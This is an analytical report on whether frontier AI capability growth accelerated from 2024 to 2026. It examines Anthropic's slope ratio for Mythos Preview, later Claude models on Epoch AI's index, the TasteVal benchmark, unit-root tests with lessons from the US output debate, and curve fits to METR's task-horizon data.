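Even knowing exactly when progress sped up would not identify the cause. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, companies let models use more computing power when answering, made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and released models that write out their reasoning. A trend line can't separate the effects of changes that happened together. It is evidence that something about AI development in 2024 led to faster measured progress, but much weaker evidence for any one of these explanations.

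The acceleration may also be narrower than the ECI's name implies. According to Epoch AI, the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check many of the answers. Progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

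WeirdML V2 doesn't settle this, because it's also a programming test with automatic scoring. If its steady trend is real, the acceleration depends on the conditions under which models work, even in programming. Testing other fields would require benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models from before and after 2024. Epoch AI describes the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

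## When a model scores above the trend, does later progress return to it?

Claude Mythos Preview (announced 7 April 2026) scored 5.8 points above a line through Anthropic's earlier frontier models on the company's own capability index. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. Anthropic's next frontier models should lose most of this lead if departures from the trend fade, as in a trend-stationary series. If departures last, as in a random walk with drift, later models should keep the lead and improve at the old rate. The lead could also grow, which would mean the trend had become steeper.

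### How Anthropic measured the jump

The Mythos Preview system card, the test report Anthropic published with the model, analyses the jump. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. If capabilities aren't improving faster than before, AI probably isn't speeding up their development, so measuring overall acceleration can at least rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

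Anthropic's measure is the slope ratio, which is the growth rate after a chosen break divided by the growth rate before it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Anthropic took Epoch AI's method for the ECI and added its own benchmark results. The new index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.
2. It kept only its own frontier models, each at its best-scoring setting.
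3. It chose a break and fitted one line to the earlier part of the series and another to the later part.
4. It divided the later slope by the earlier one, and repeated this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

The ratio of growth after the break to growth before it was 2.00 with the break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.86 at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 at Opus 4.6. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break 73 days later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

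### Why the latest break gives the largest ratio

All three ratios reflect the same jump. Suppose every model up to Opus 4.6 lies exactly on a line with slope b, and the newest model is d points above it. A least-squares line fitted from the break model onwards then gives

slope ratio = 1 + (d / b) · (t_new − t̄) / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where the t_i are the release dates in years and t̄ is their average. If the later segment contains only the break model and the newest model, this simplifies to 1 + d / (b · g), with g the time between them. The shorter the gap, the less time there is to spread the same lead over, and the faster growth appears.

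The last column of the table applies the formula to Mythos Preview, with d = 5.8 and b = 13.6.

| Break at | Time to Mythos Preview | Anthropic's ratio | Ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 190 days | 2.00 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 134 days | 1.86 | 2.1 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 61 days | 4.28 | 3.6 |

The formula reproduces the large difference between the latest break and the other two, but not the order of the two earlier ones. Real models scatter around the line, which can easily change a slope fitted to three or four of them.

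The shortest window is also the most sensitive to errors. If Mythos Preview's true score were 2 points lower, the formula's ratio would fall from 3.6 to 2.7 with the break at Opus 4.6, but only from 1.7 to 1.5 with the break at Sonnet 4.5. The release date also matters. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month earlier, the ratio at Opus 4.6 would have been 7.0, and if it had done so a month later, the ratio would have been 2.4.

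Anthropic warns that the error bars on Mythos Preview's score are large, because most benchmarks are too easy for the model and few of them help to estimate its score. It says the greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make the jump bigger or smaller. Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also re-estimated the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it came out. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the faster trend will continue.

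The cause of the jump affects what to expect next. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributes the gains it can identify to human research, done without significant help from AI. The details are confidential, so the public can't check this, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more information. In the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes the jump to Mythos Preview's extra size. Either could raise scores permanently, but neither would make them grow faster afterwards unless Anthropic kept finding similar advances or making its models still larger.

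By contrast, the slope could stay steeper if AI were speeding up its own development. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic doesn't expect overall progress to speed up that much, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

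### Why Opus 4.7 is weak evidence of a return to the trend

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the new model's system card, the company placed it about 1.0 point above the line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, within the error bars of the historical trend. There are three reasons not to read this as a quick return to the old trend.

Opus 4.7 was not a frontier model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the model did not match Mythos Preview, which only selected technology and cybersecurity companies could use. Releasing the weaker model did not lower Anthropic's best score, which stayed 5.8 points above the line's April value, and Opus 4.7 did not enter the slope ratio.

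Nine days is also too short for a gradual return. If half of a deviation from the trend remains after a year, more than 98% of it remains after nine days. Mean reversion can explain such a fast drop only if each model's score scatters independently around the trend line and Mythos Preview happened to land far above it.

Finally, the two models belong to different product lines. If Mythos Preview's lead came from its size, we would not expect a smaller Opus model to share it. The Opus models could then stay on the old trend for years while the Mythos models stayed above it.

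Keeping only frontier models also hides a return to trend. If Anthropic's models had gone back to the old trend line for good, none would have beaten Mythos Preview until the line reached its score, around 10 September 2026. Until then, every new model would have been left out of the series. The return to trend would therefore appear as a run of releases without a new record, and a slope ratio calculated only from record-setting models would not change.

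Anthropic's later system cards describe two models that did not surpass the company's best. Anthropic (2026) concluded in the May card for Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The July *System Card* for Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If the AECI ranks both models the same way, neither would enter the slope ratio.

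Fable 5 came out in June. Anthropic describes it and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and goes to a small number of trusted partners. Of the models in these three cards, only the one behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have extended Anthropic's frontier.

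### The later Claude models on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's public index provides a separate measure of Anthropic's models. Its September 2026 data have no score for Mythos Preview but include the models released before and after it. A line fitted to the nine record-setting Claude models from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 rises 14.0 points a year. The later models compare with this line as follows.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Claude line on that date | Departure |
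|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 155.8 | +0.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 157.4 | +0.3 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 157.9 | +4.6 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 159.6 | +2.0 |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on Anthropic's old trend line. Two months after Mythos Preview, Fable 5 was about four months ahead of the line, and even the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the model, 159.3, was above it. A second model this far above the trend counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was just a lucky result. Opus 5's lead is smaller than the uncertainty in its score, so it's unclear whether the Opus models had also begun to rise above the line.

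Whether Fable 5 counts as a jump depends on which models define the trend. It scored 4.6 points above the Claude line but only half a point above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models from all companies. The Claude line had been about four points below Epoch AI's line, so Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors. A lead over one company's trend can last even if the overall frontier has not sped up.

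Epoch AI's overall frontier shows no jump in spring 2026 comparable to Anthropic's. The 13 record-setting reasoning models in its data scatter around their trend line by about 1.2 points. o1 had the largest lead, at 1.7 points, and the next record-setter, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was slightly below the line three and a half months later. GPT-5 Pro was 2.2 points below the line in October 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro was back on it two months later. Small departures in this series have tended to disappear within months. However, departures from a fitted line always average zero, so some apparent return is guaranteed. A formal test is needed to distinguish a real return from this effect.

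Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167. The frontier had risen 17 points since GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 16 points a year. This rate also depends on the starting model, and is 14 points a year from o1 and 18 from GPT-5 Pro, which was well below the line. GPT-6 Astra scored less than two points above the line that Epoch AI had fitted before its release, well inside the 90% band of 162 to 171.

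The next record may have been further above the trend. The index's page for Opus 4.7, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, listed 173 as the best score of any model in mid-November 2026. The September line reaches 168 by then, with a band from 165 to 174. Re-estimated scores probably account for about one point of the five-point gap, since Opus 4.7's own score had risen from 155.9 to 157. The remaining lead of around four points is larger than any earlier one in the series but still inside the band.

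Mythos Preview's AECI score can't be added to Epoch AI's public ECI series. Anthropic warns that only a few models and benchmarks link its internal results to the public ones, and that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The estimated AECI growth rate before Mythos Preview also fell from 15.7 points a year in that model's system card to 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card nine days later, presumably because Anthropic re-estimated the scores or used a different set of models. An error of two or three points in aligning the scales would barely affect a trend over several years, but it would be about half the size of the jump.

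### A second break, with more models after it

A better test of whether faster growth lasts needs several frontier models after the break. TasteVal, a benchmark that Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, has eleven. It measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results, which is one part of research taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested plans the experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 always codes and runs them. This separates skill at planning from skill at programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

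The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert baseline needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, six times on each task, and fitted the trend to the 17 that were at the frontier when released. The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5, the first model to clearly outperform the experts.

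To look for a break in the trend, they fitted separate lines before and after each release date that had at least three models on each side, without requiring the lines to meet. To account for searching many dates, they repeated the scan on 3,000 artificial series with no break, built by resampling the scatter around a single line. In the real data, the F statistic was largest, at 26.5, for the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand of the artificial series had an F that large.

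The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54 months) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). The second interval allows for uncertainty about the break date, which fell on 11 December in 48% of the bootstrap samples and usually on a nearby release in the rest. Leaving out the two newest models barely changed the typical estimate of the later doubling time, but it reduced the share of samples with a significant break to 82%.

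This break comes much more from faster growth than from a one-off jump. Refitting the 17 published multipliers on a logarithmic scale gives a sum of squared errors of 10.9 with a single line, 8.1 with a jump in December 2025 and an unchanged slope, and 2.1 with separate lines before and after the break. The separate lines imply a jump of about 1.5 times at the break, but the multiplier rose more than eightfold between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. At the old rate, it would have risen about 1.6-fold.

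The same runs showed no significant acceleration on a second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of how much chip time the model used. This multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8 months). Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores in less than half the time, but its final scores were only 14% better. The faster trend is therefore in how quickly models reach good results, and it may not apply to how good their final results are.

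The scan found no significant break in the performance multiplier. The most likely break was on the same day, 11 December, but 12% of the artificial series gave an F-statistic at least as large. Separate lines fitted to the published values give doubling times of about 28 months before that date and 11 months after it. With so few models, the data fit either a modest acceleration or steady growth.

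TasteVal's fast trend also covers only nine months, and its tasks can be scored quickly and reliably, unlike most research. Jaffe and Sherburn found no novel inventions in the 540 official submissions they classified, and they warn that progress may slow if further gains require original ideas. Forecasts depend heavily on whether the fast trend continues. The AI Futures Model simulates how AI that helps with research could speed up AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn entered their faster growth rate and assumed it would continue, the share of simulations in which improvements in research taste alone produce ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%.

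### How many later models would settle it?

After a jump, the frontier either grows at the old rate from a higher level or grows faster than before. To tell these apart, an analyst can fit a line to the model that jumped and the frontier models after it, and compare its slope with the old one. Suppose there are n models in this fit, spaced Δ years apart, and they scatter independently around their line with a standard deviation of s points. The standard error of the new slope is

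s / (Δ · √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

An increase in slope has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. The table shows how many frontier models are needed after the jump to reach that threshold. These counts are for an old rate of 14 points a year and a new record every two months, roughly how often Anthropic set one before Mythos Preview.

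| New growth rate | Later models needed, scatter of 1.5 points | Later models needed, scatter of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old rate | 5 (10 months) | 8 (16 months) |
| 2 times | 3 (6 months) | 5 (10 months) |
| 4 times | 1 (2 months) | 2 (4 months) |

A scatter of 1.5 points is slightly more than the Claude models show on Epoch AI's index. Three points may be more realistic for models too capable for most benchmarks.

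These counts are optimistic because they assume the old slope and the size of the scatter are known. They also include the model that scored above the trend. Analysts notice such a model because its score is high, and part of that score may be measurement error that later models won't share. If so, growth after it will look slower than it was. Leaving the model out of the fit avoids this problem but means waiting for one more model.

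If departures from the trend last, as in a random walk, only a longer record helps detect a change in the rate of progress. With yearly shocks of 3 points, an increase to 1.5 times the old rate would take about 17 months to detect.

In Anthropic's case, Fable 5 is the only later model up to July 2026 that clearly could have extended the frontier. If growth had continued at four times the old rate after Mythos Preview, a June model would have been about 13 points above the old line. Fable 5's lead on Epoch AI's index was 4.6 points, and differences between the two indices are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A doubled growth rate would have put the June model about 8 points above the line, and a one-time jump that lasted would have put it about 6 points above. Those two predictions are too close to tell apart using a single model.

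## Can unit-root tests show whether departures from the trend last?

A departure from the trend fades if r, the share of it that survives one period, is below 1. If r equals 1, the departure lasts, and the series is said to have a unit root. A unit-root test checks whether the data are compatible with r = 1. Correcting the standard error of a fitted line for correlated departures is a poor substitute for this test. In Silva Lopes's simulated random walks with 30 observations and no drift, the correction reduced the rate of falsely detected trends only from 77% to 69%.

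The analyses of AI trends by Epoch AI, METR and Anthropic described above compare fitted lines, and none relies on a unit-root test. With the records available so far, such a test would have little chance of showing whether departures from the trend last.

### Two tests with opposite assumptions

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed the best-known test in the 1970s. It follows from the trend-stationary model y(t) = a + b·t + u(t), with u(t) = r·u(t−1) + e(t). Rearranging the two equations gives

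y(t) − y(t−1) = α + β·t + γ·y(t−1) + e(t)

where γ = r − 1, β = b·(1 − r) and α = a·(1 − r) + b·r. If r = 1, then γ and β are both zero and the equation becomes a random walk with drift. If r is below 1, γ is negative, so growth is slower after a score above the line than after one below it. In the earlier example of a model 6 points above a line that rises 15 points a year, r = 0.5 gives γ = −0.5, and the lead takes 3 points off the next year's gain.

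The null hypothesis, kept unless the data contradict it, is that γ = 0, meaning that shocks are permanent. The analyst estimates γ by least squares and divides the estimate by its standard error. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the null if the result were below −1.65. Here the threshold is −3.41 for long series and −3.60 for 25 observations, because any series appears to return somewhat to a line fitted to it, as noted for the ECI series, and even a true random walk tends to produce a negative estimate of γ. A random walk has a true r of 1, but with n observations the estimate is on average about 10/n too low, so it averages roughly 0.6 for 25 observations.

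Shocks in real data are often correlated from one period to the next, so analysts add earlier changes in the series, called lags, to the test equation. Nelson and Murray (1997), in *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP*, found that the method for choosing the number of lags affects the result. They simulated series with permanent shocks and chose the lags by starting with many and dropping the unimportant ones. The test wrongly rejected permanent shocks in about 10% of series with 62 observations, twice the intended rate, and in only a slightly smaller share of series with 125.

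Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published a test in 1992, now known as KPSS, that reverses the null hypothesis. It assumes that departures fade unless the data contradict this. The analyst fits a straight line, adds up the departures from the first date to date t to get a running total S(t), and calculates

KPSS = Σ S(t)² / (n² · v)

where v is the variance of the departures, adjusted for the correlation between neighbouring ones. Short-lived departures soon cancel out, so the running total stays small. Lasting departures pile up, and a value above 0.146 rejects the null at the 5% level. The analyst has to decide how many neighbouring departures to include in the adjustment. If there are too few, slowly fading departures look permanent, and if there are too many, the test rarely rejects anything. With a dozen observations this choice can decide the outcome.

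### Why a failure to reject settles nothing

Either test may fail to reject its null hypothesis because the null is true or because the record is too short. Analysts often overlook the second possibility. For instance, the lecture slides *Eco 4306 Economic and Business Forecasting Lecture 18* apply the Dickey–Fuller test with a trend to US real GDP, report a p-value of 0.88, and conclude that output has a unit root. The result shows only that the data are compatible with a unit root. The slides also say that a fixed trend whose level or slope changed could explain the path of output after the 2008–2009 recession.

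The strength of the evidence from a failure to reject depends on the test's power, its chance of rejecting a false null. Suppose a Dickey–Fuller test at the 5% level has 10% power against fading departures. It then fails to reject in 95% of records with permanent shocks and in 90% of records with fading ones. Someone who considered the two equally likely should raise the probability of permanent shocks from 50% to only 51%. A rejection would be more informative, but would raise the probability of fading departures only to 67%.

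Running both tests helps a little. If neither rejects, the data don't show which description is right. If both reject, neither description fits, perhaps because the trend has a break.

### How many years of data a test needs

More frequent observations add less power than one might expect. *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis* (Perron and Shiller, 1985) compared records that covered the same number of years but were sampled at different frequencies. Over a wide range of cases, power depended more on the span in years than on the number of observations. In one simple test, based on runs, power fell rapidly once the number of observations passed a certain point.

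The reason is that a departure has less time to fade between observations when they are closer together. Suppose departures decay at a rate d per year, so that a share e^(−d·g) survives a gap of g years. For short gaps, 1 − r is approximately d·g. Observing twice as often doubles n but halves 1 − r, so their product stays the same:

n · (1 − r) ≈ n · d · g = d · S

In large samples, the test's power depends on d·S, where S is the span of the record in years. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996), in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, calculated the highest power a test can achieve when the level and slope of the trend are unknown. At the 5% level, such a test has a 50% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that shocks are permanent when d·S is 13.5. The ordinary Dickey–Fuller test reaches the same power when d·S is about 16.9, which is 1.25 times as large.

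Much of that requirement comes from having to estimate the trend. Marsh (2019), in *Properties of the power envelope for tests*, notes that a product of 7 is enough when the series has no trend, so allowing for one is equivalent to discarding 48% of the data. Over a short record, a slowly fading departure looks much like part of the slope, so the fitted line absorbs it. Marsh also proves that when the product is close to zero, the gain in statistical power over the 5% false-positive rate is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the product if there is a trend, and to its square if there isn't. An extra year of data therefore helps very little at first.

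The half-life of a departure is 0.693/d, so even odds require a record about 19.5 half-lives long. The table gives the chances for 3.5 years of data, roughly the span of the ECI frontier from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, and for seven years, roughly the span of METR's series. These chances come from the power figures of Elliott and colleagues.

| Half-life of a departure | Years for even odds, best test | Years for even odds, ordinary Dickey–Fuller | Best chance with 3.5 years | Best chance with 7 years |
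|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19.5 | 24.3 | 5–10% | about 10% |
| 6 months | 9.7 | 12.2 | about 10% | about 25% |
| 3 months | 4.9 | 6.1 | about 25% | about 80% |
| 1 month | 1.6 | 2.0 | 99% | almost 100% |

These chances are too high for AI records because they assume many observations, and METR's TH1.1 record has only 14 models. Even if every departure vanished before the next release, the ordinary Dickey–Fuller test would have only about an even chance of rejecting permanent shocks, by a rough calculation. If departures had a half-life of three months and releases were evenly spaced, its chance would be about 30%, compared with the 80% that the best test could reach with plentiful data.

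Tests on larger samples also have less power than the theory predicts. In simulations with 100 observations and a product of 20, Elliott and colleagues' improved version of the Dickey–Fuller test rejected permanent shocks 61% of the time, compared with 81% in large-sample theory. With the number of lags fixed at eight, it rejected them only 33% of the time. Podivinsky and King (2000), in *The Exact Power Envelope of Tests for a Unit Root*, calculated the highest achievable power for fixed sample sizes and also concluded that these tests lack power.

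An ECI series that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 would have to run until early 2028 for the best test to have an even chance of detecting that departures from the trend fade with a three-month half-life. For a one-year half-life, it would have to run until autumn 2042. Both dates assume a constant growth rate. That becomes less likely as the series gets longer, and a change in the growth rate can mislead the test.

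### The dispute over US output

Economists have argued about these problems for decades using much longer records. According to Nelson and Murray's history of the dispute, economists used to treat US output as fluctuating around a fixed trend line. Then in 1982 Nelson and Plosser showed that data from 1909 to 1970 were consistent with permanent shocks. If output returns to the same line after each shock, monetary policy can be judged by how close it keeps output to that line, but if shocks are permanent, economists also have to explain what moves the trend.

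In 1989 Perron used the same data and rejected the hypothesis that shocks are permanent, after allowing for a single drop in the level of the trend in 1929. If such a drop is ignored, output stays below the old trend line year after year, as it would after an ordinary shock that never faded. Perron took the date of the break as known. In 1992 Zivot and Andrews searched for the date, raised the threshold for rejection to allow for the search, and still rejected permanent shocks.

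An ignored change in slope has a similar effect. Suppose the ECI frontier rises 8.3 points a year for two years and then 15.5 points a year for two more, roughly the change that Epoch AI estimated for 2024. A single line through all four years is about 3.6 points too low at both ends and 3.6 points too high in the middle, so the scores stay below it throughout the middle two years. Record-setting reasoning models scatter around their own line by only about 1.2 points, so these long departures would largely determine the test's result. The test could easily fail to reject the hypothesis that shocks are permanent, even if every real departure faded within weeks. Starting the window after the break avoids this error but leaves a shorter span of data.

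Whether shocks to US output appeared to last depended on the data window. Researchers could extend the output record back to the 19th century, and De Long and Summers, in *On the Existence and Interpretation of a Unit Root in US GNP*, rejected a random walk using about a century of data. They found that shocks had little persistence before the Second World War or over the whole century, whereas other economists had found strong persistence in more recent periods.

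In the mid-1990s several research groups extended the data back to 1870 and rejected permanent shocks without needing a break in the trend. Diebold and Senhadji, in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* (1996), argued against the common view that output data could not distinguish permanent shocks from ones that fade. Under the rule of 19.5 half-lives, the 62 years from 1909 to 1970 give the best test an even chance of rejecting permanent shocks only if departures have a half-life of 3.2 years or less. The 125 years from 1870 to 1994 raise this limit to 6.4 years.

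Nelson and Murray replied that the longer record mixed periods too different to test together. Output varied about four times as much between 1930 and 1945 as after the war. In addition, researchers had reconstructed the figures from before 1929 by drawing trends between benchmark years and adding estimated deviations. This method could itself make output seem to return to a trend line.

To see how unusual years affect unit-root tests, Nelson and Murray simulated series with permanent shocks and lowered only the 1930 value, by up to a third. The tests then wrongly rejected permanent shocks in a large share of the series. A longer record reduced this error. When the analyst searched for the date of a break, an ordinary t-test also found a significant shift in level in more than 90% of simulated series that had none.

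Nelson and Murray preferred the more uniform post-war data, which did not support a fixed trend. A fixed trend would have put the economy 8% below trend in 1994, which they considered implausible. A shorter window avoids mixing different periods but gives the test less power, so failing to reject a unit root in post-war data is only weak evidence that shocks are permanent.

The question remained unsettled even with more than a century of data. *Further Evidence on the Uncertain (Fractional) Unit Root in Real GNP* applies tests whose null is trend stationarity to Diebold and Senhadji's data, and they reject that too. One alternative is a long-memory series, in which departures fade at a rate that slows over time. A half-life estimated from the first few months would then understate how long departures last.

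The choice between the two descriptions affects forecasts, but Clements and Hendry (2000) acknowledge in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* that it can be hard to make in practice.

### Why AI records don't suit the standard tests

The usual thresholds for unit-root tests assume that scores can move in either direction and arrive at regular intervals. Frontier AI scores do neither, and their estimation errors can look like mean reversion.

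A series of records cannot fall, so a lead that fades shows up only as a pause before the next record, as noted for Anthropic's models. The same pause can follow a permanent setback, because new models have to get back to the old record before they can beat it. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the last record was above the old trend line or on it, and a short series doesn't locate that line precisely. Including leading companies' main releases even when they set no record would show some of the falls that the frontier filter hides.

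**Release dates are irregular.** The Dickey–Fuller equation uses the same r for every step, but how much of a departure survives depends on the time between releases. With a half-life of three months, 89% survives the shortest gap between reasoning-model records in the ECI data (16 days) and 45% survives the longest (104 days). The average growth between records also varies with the gap, from 0.6 to 4 points. An analyst who numbers the models 1, 2, 3 and so on would mistake some of this variation for shocks.

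The analyst can instead estimate the decay rate d directly from the actual dates:

u(next) = e^(−d·gap) · u(now) + shock

The variance of the shock also has to depend on the length of the gap. The standard thresholds no longer apply, so the analyst would have to find new ones by simulating random walks on the real release dates, adding realistic score errors and keeping only the record scores. This would control the rate of false rejections, but the test would still lack power.

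**Estimation error in benchmark scores can make permanent shocks look temporary.** If an error makes one model's score 2 points too high and the next model's score is accurate, the measured rise to the first model is 2 points too large and the rise to the next is 2 points too small. This reversal resembles a fading departure from the trend, even when real shocks are permanent. In simulations by Elliott and colleagues, the ordinary Dickey–Fuller test with a 5% level wrongly rejected permanent shocks 9% of the time when the errors were about 1.4 times as large as the real shocks, and 58% of the time when they were about 4.5 times as large. These ratios are calculated from the correlations in the simulated data.

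Errors in ECI scores may well be larger than the shocks between records. Reasoning-model records are 53 days apart on average. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical shock over such a gap is about 1.1 points. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points, although the part specific to that model is smaller because some of the error is shared with other models tested on the same benchmarks. More frequent releases make the problem worse because they reduce the real shocks between models without reducing the errors in their scores.

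Adding lags can correct for these errors if the series is long enough. With eight lags, the improved test's worst-case false rejection rate fell from 58% to 9%, but 13 records are far too few to estimate that many lags. Short series also produce misleading estimates of r. In *'Weak' trends for inference and forecasting in finite samples*, Chevillon (2004) simulated random walks with drift, each with 25 observations, and fitted them without a trend term. When the random changes were negatively correlated, the estimate of r could be far below its true value of 1, and the steady drift then looked like a return to an average level.

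**Carrying scores forward adds no information.** Repeating the best score each day until a new model beats it produces a regular daily series. This turns the 13 reasoning-model records into more than 600 observations, but the score still changes on only 12 days after the first release. The span stays the same, so d·S does too. The repeated scores also create an artificial pattern in which the departure falls by about 0.04 points a day as the line rises, then jumps at the next record. A formula that treats each day as independent would make the standard error of the slope about seven times too small.

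Pooling separate series for several companies could add information without waiting for more years of data. If the companies' departures were independent, each series would provide new evidence about how quickly departures fade. But companies adopt each other's methods, and Epoch AI scores their models on many of the same benchmarks, so the series share some shocks and errors. Each company also needs its own trend line, and estimating it uses up part of the extra information.

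## Can the data tell steady growth from accelerating or flattening growth?

The tests for unit roots and breaks assume the trend is made of straight lines, but the growth rate may change gradually, making the trend a curve. On a log scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, accelerating growth bends upwards, and growth towards a ceiling bends downwards. These shapes lead to very different forecasts, but they can look almost the same over the years covered by the data.

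### Why a short window makes a curve look straight

Let y(t) be the time horizon counted in doublings, and let m be the midpoint of the window. Close to m, any smooth curve is approximately

y(t) ≈ y(m) + g·(t − m) + ½·q·(t − m)²

Here g is the growth rate at the midpoint and q is the change in that rate per year. Growth is steady if q is zero, accelerating if q is positive and flattening if q is negative. In a window of L years, the best straight line differs from this curve by q·L²/12 at both ends and by half as much in the middle. Halving the window therefore makes these differences a quarter as large.

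Suppose the growth rate rises each year by half a doubling per year. A straight line fitted to a two-year window of this trend would be off by at most 0.17 doublings within the window, or about 12% of the time horizon. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave typical error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for recent models. Errors that large would hide the acceleration. Five years after the window ends, however, the actual horizon would be almost nine doublings, or a factor of nearly 500, above the line.

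With n models spaced d years apart and an independent scatter of s doublings, the standard error of q is

2s / (d² · √(n(n² − 1)(n² − 4) / 180))

The table applies this to windows like METR's, with a scatter of half a doubling and evenly spaced models.

| Window starts in | Models | Span in years | Measured growth, doublings per year | Standard error of the yearly change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
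| 2019 | 14 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 2023 | 11 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 9 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

In the 2024 window, two standard errors on the annual change in the growth rate are 3.2 doublings per year. The data would be equally compatible with growth that stops about 15 months after the window's midpoint and growth that rises from four doublings a year to more than seven within a year.

The small error for the 2019 window applies only if one smooth curve describes the whole record. If the growth rate changed once, in 2024, the fitted curve would still bend upward, and a forecaster who extended it would predict that growth would keep accelerating indefinitely.

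### Four curves that fit METR's task results

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes to the results on METR's revised task suite, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Moss estimated everything together, rather than in METR's two steps, using a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior probability for each possible value and updates it on the data. It uses the same logistic formula as the ECI, but with a difficulty and a slope for each task instead of each benchmark.

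A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. The random part is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. The ability of AI models follows a curve over their release dates, also with a random part for each model.

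The linear curve represents steady exponential growth, and the quadratic represents acceleration. The power law can either accelerate or flatten, and the saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. Moss compared the four using a predictive score, which adds up the log probabilities that each fitted curve gives to results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for all four.

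The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches each of two horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some forecasters treat the longer horizon, 125 years, as the level needed to automate programming.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
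| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The gap between the linear and quadratic curves grows from 10 months at the first threshold to 31 months at the second. Moss concludes that the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's prior beliefs about the curve's shape.

These dates aren't directly comparable with METR's for a work-month of 167 hours, because the month in the table appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours. Moss's linear curve doubles every 4.3 months. If it reached only 167 hours in September 2028, it would have been at about 45 minutes in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. If the table does use calendar months, the linear curve would reach 167 hours around December 2027, about nine months before the date in the table.

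The predictive score is also a weak test of the trend's shape. Each model's ability includes its own random term, so its many task results largely determine the ability estimate, whichever curve relates ability to release date. If the score leaves out one result at a time, as it usually does, all four curves should predict the omitted results about equally well. Testing the curves on models released later, as Epoch AI did to compare its eight curves, is a more direct test of shape.

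Moss found one hint of acceleration. The power law's estimated exponent implied faster-than-exponential growth, and the data did not support slower growth under that model. But the saturating curve fitted about as well, so this is a hint of acceleration only if one assumes in advance that growth has no ceiling.

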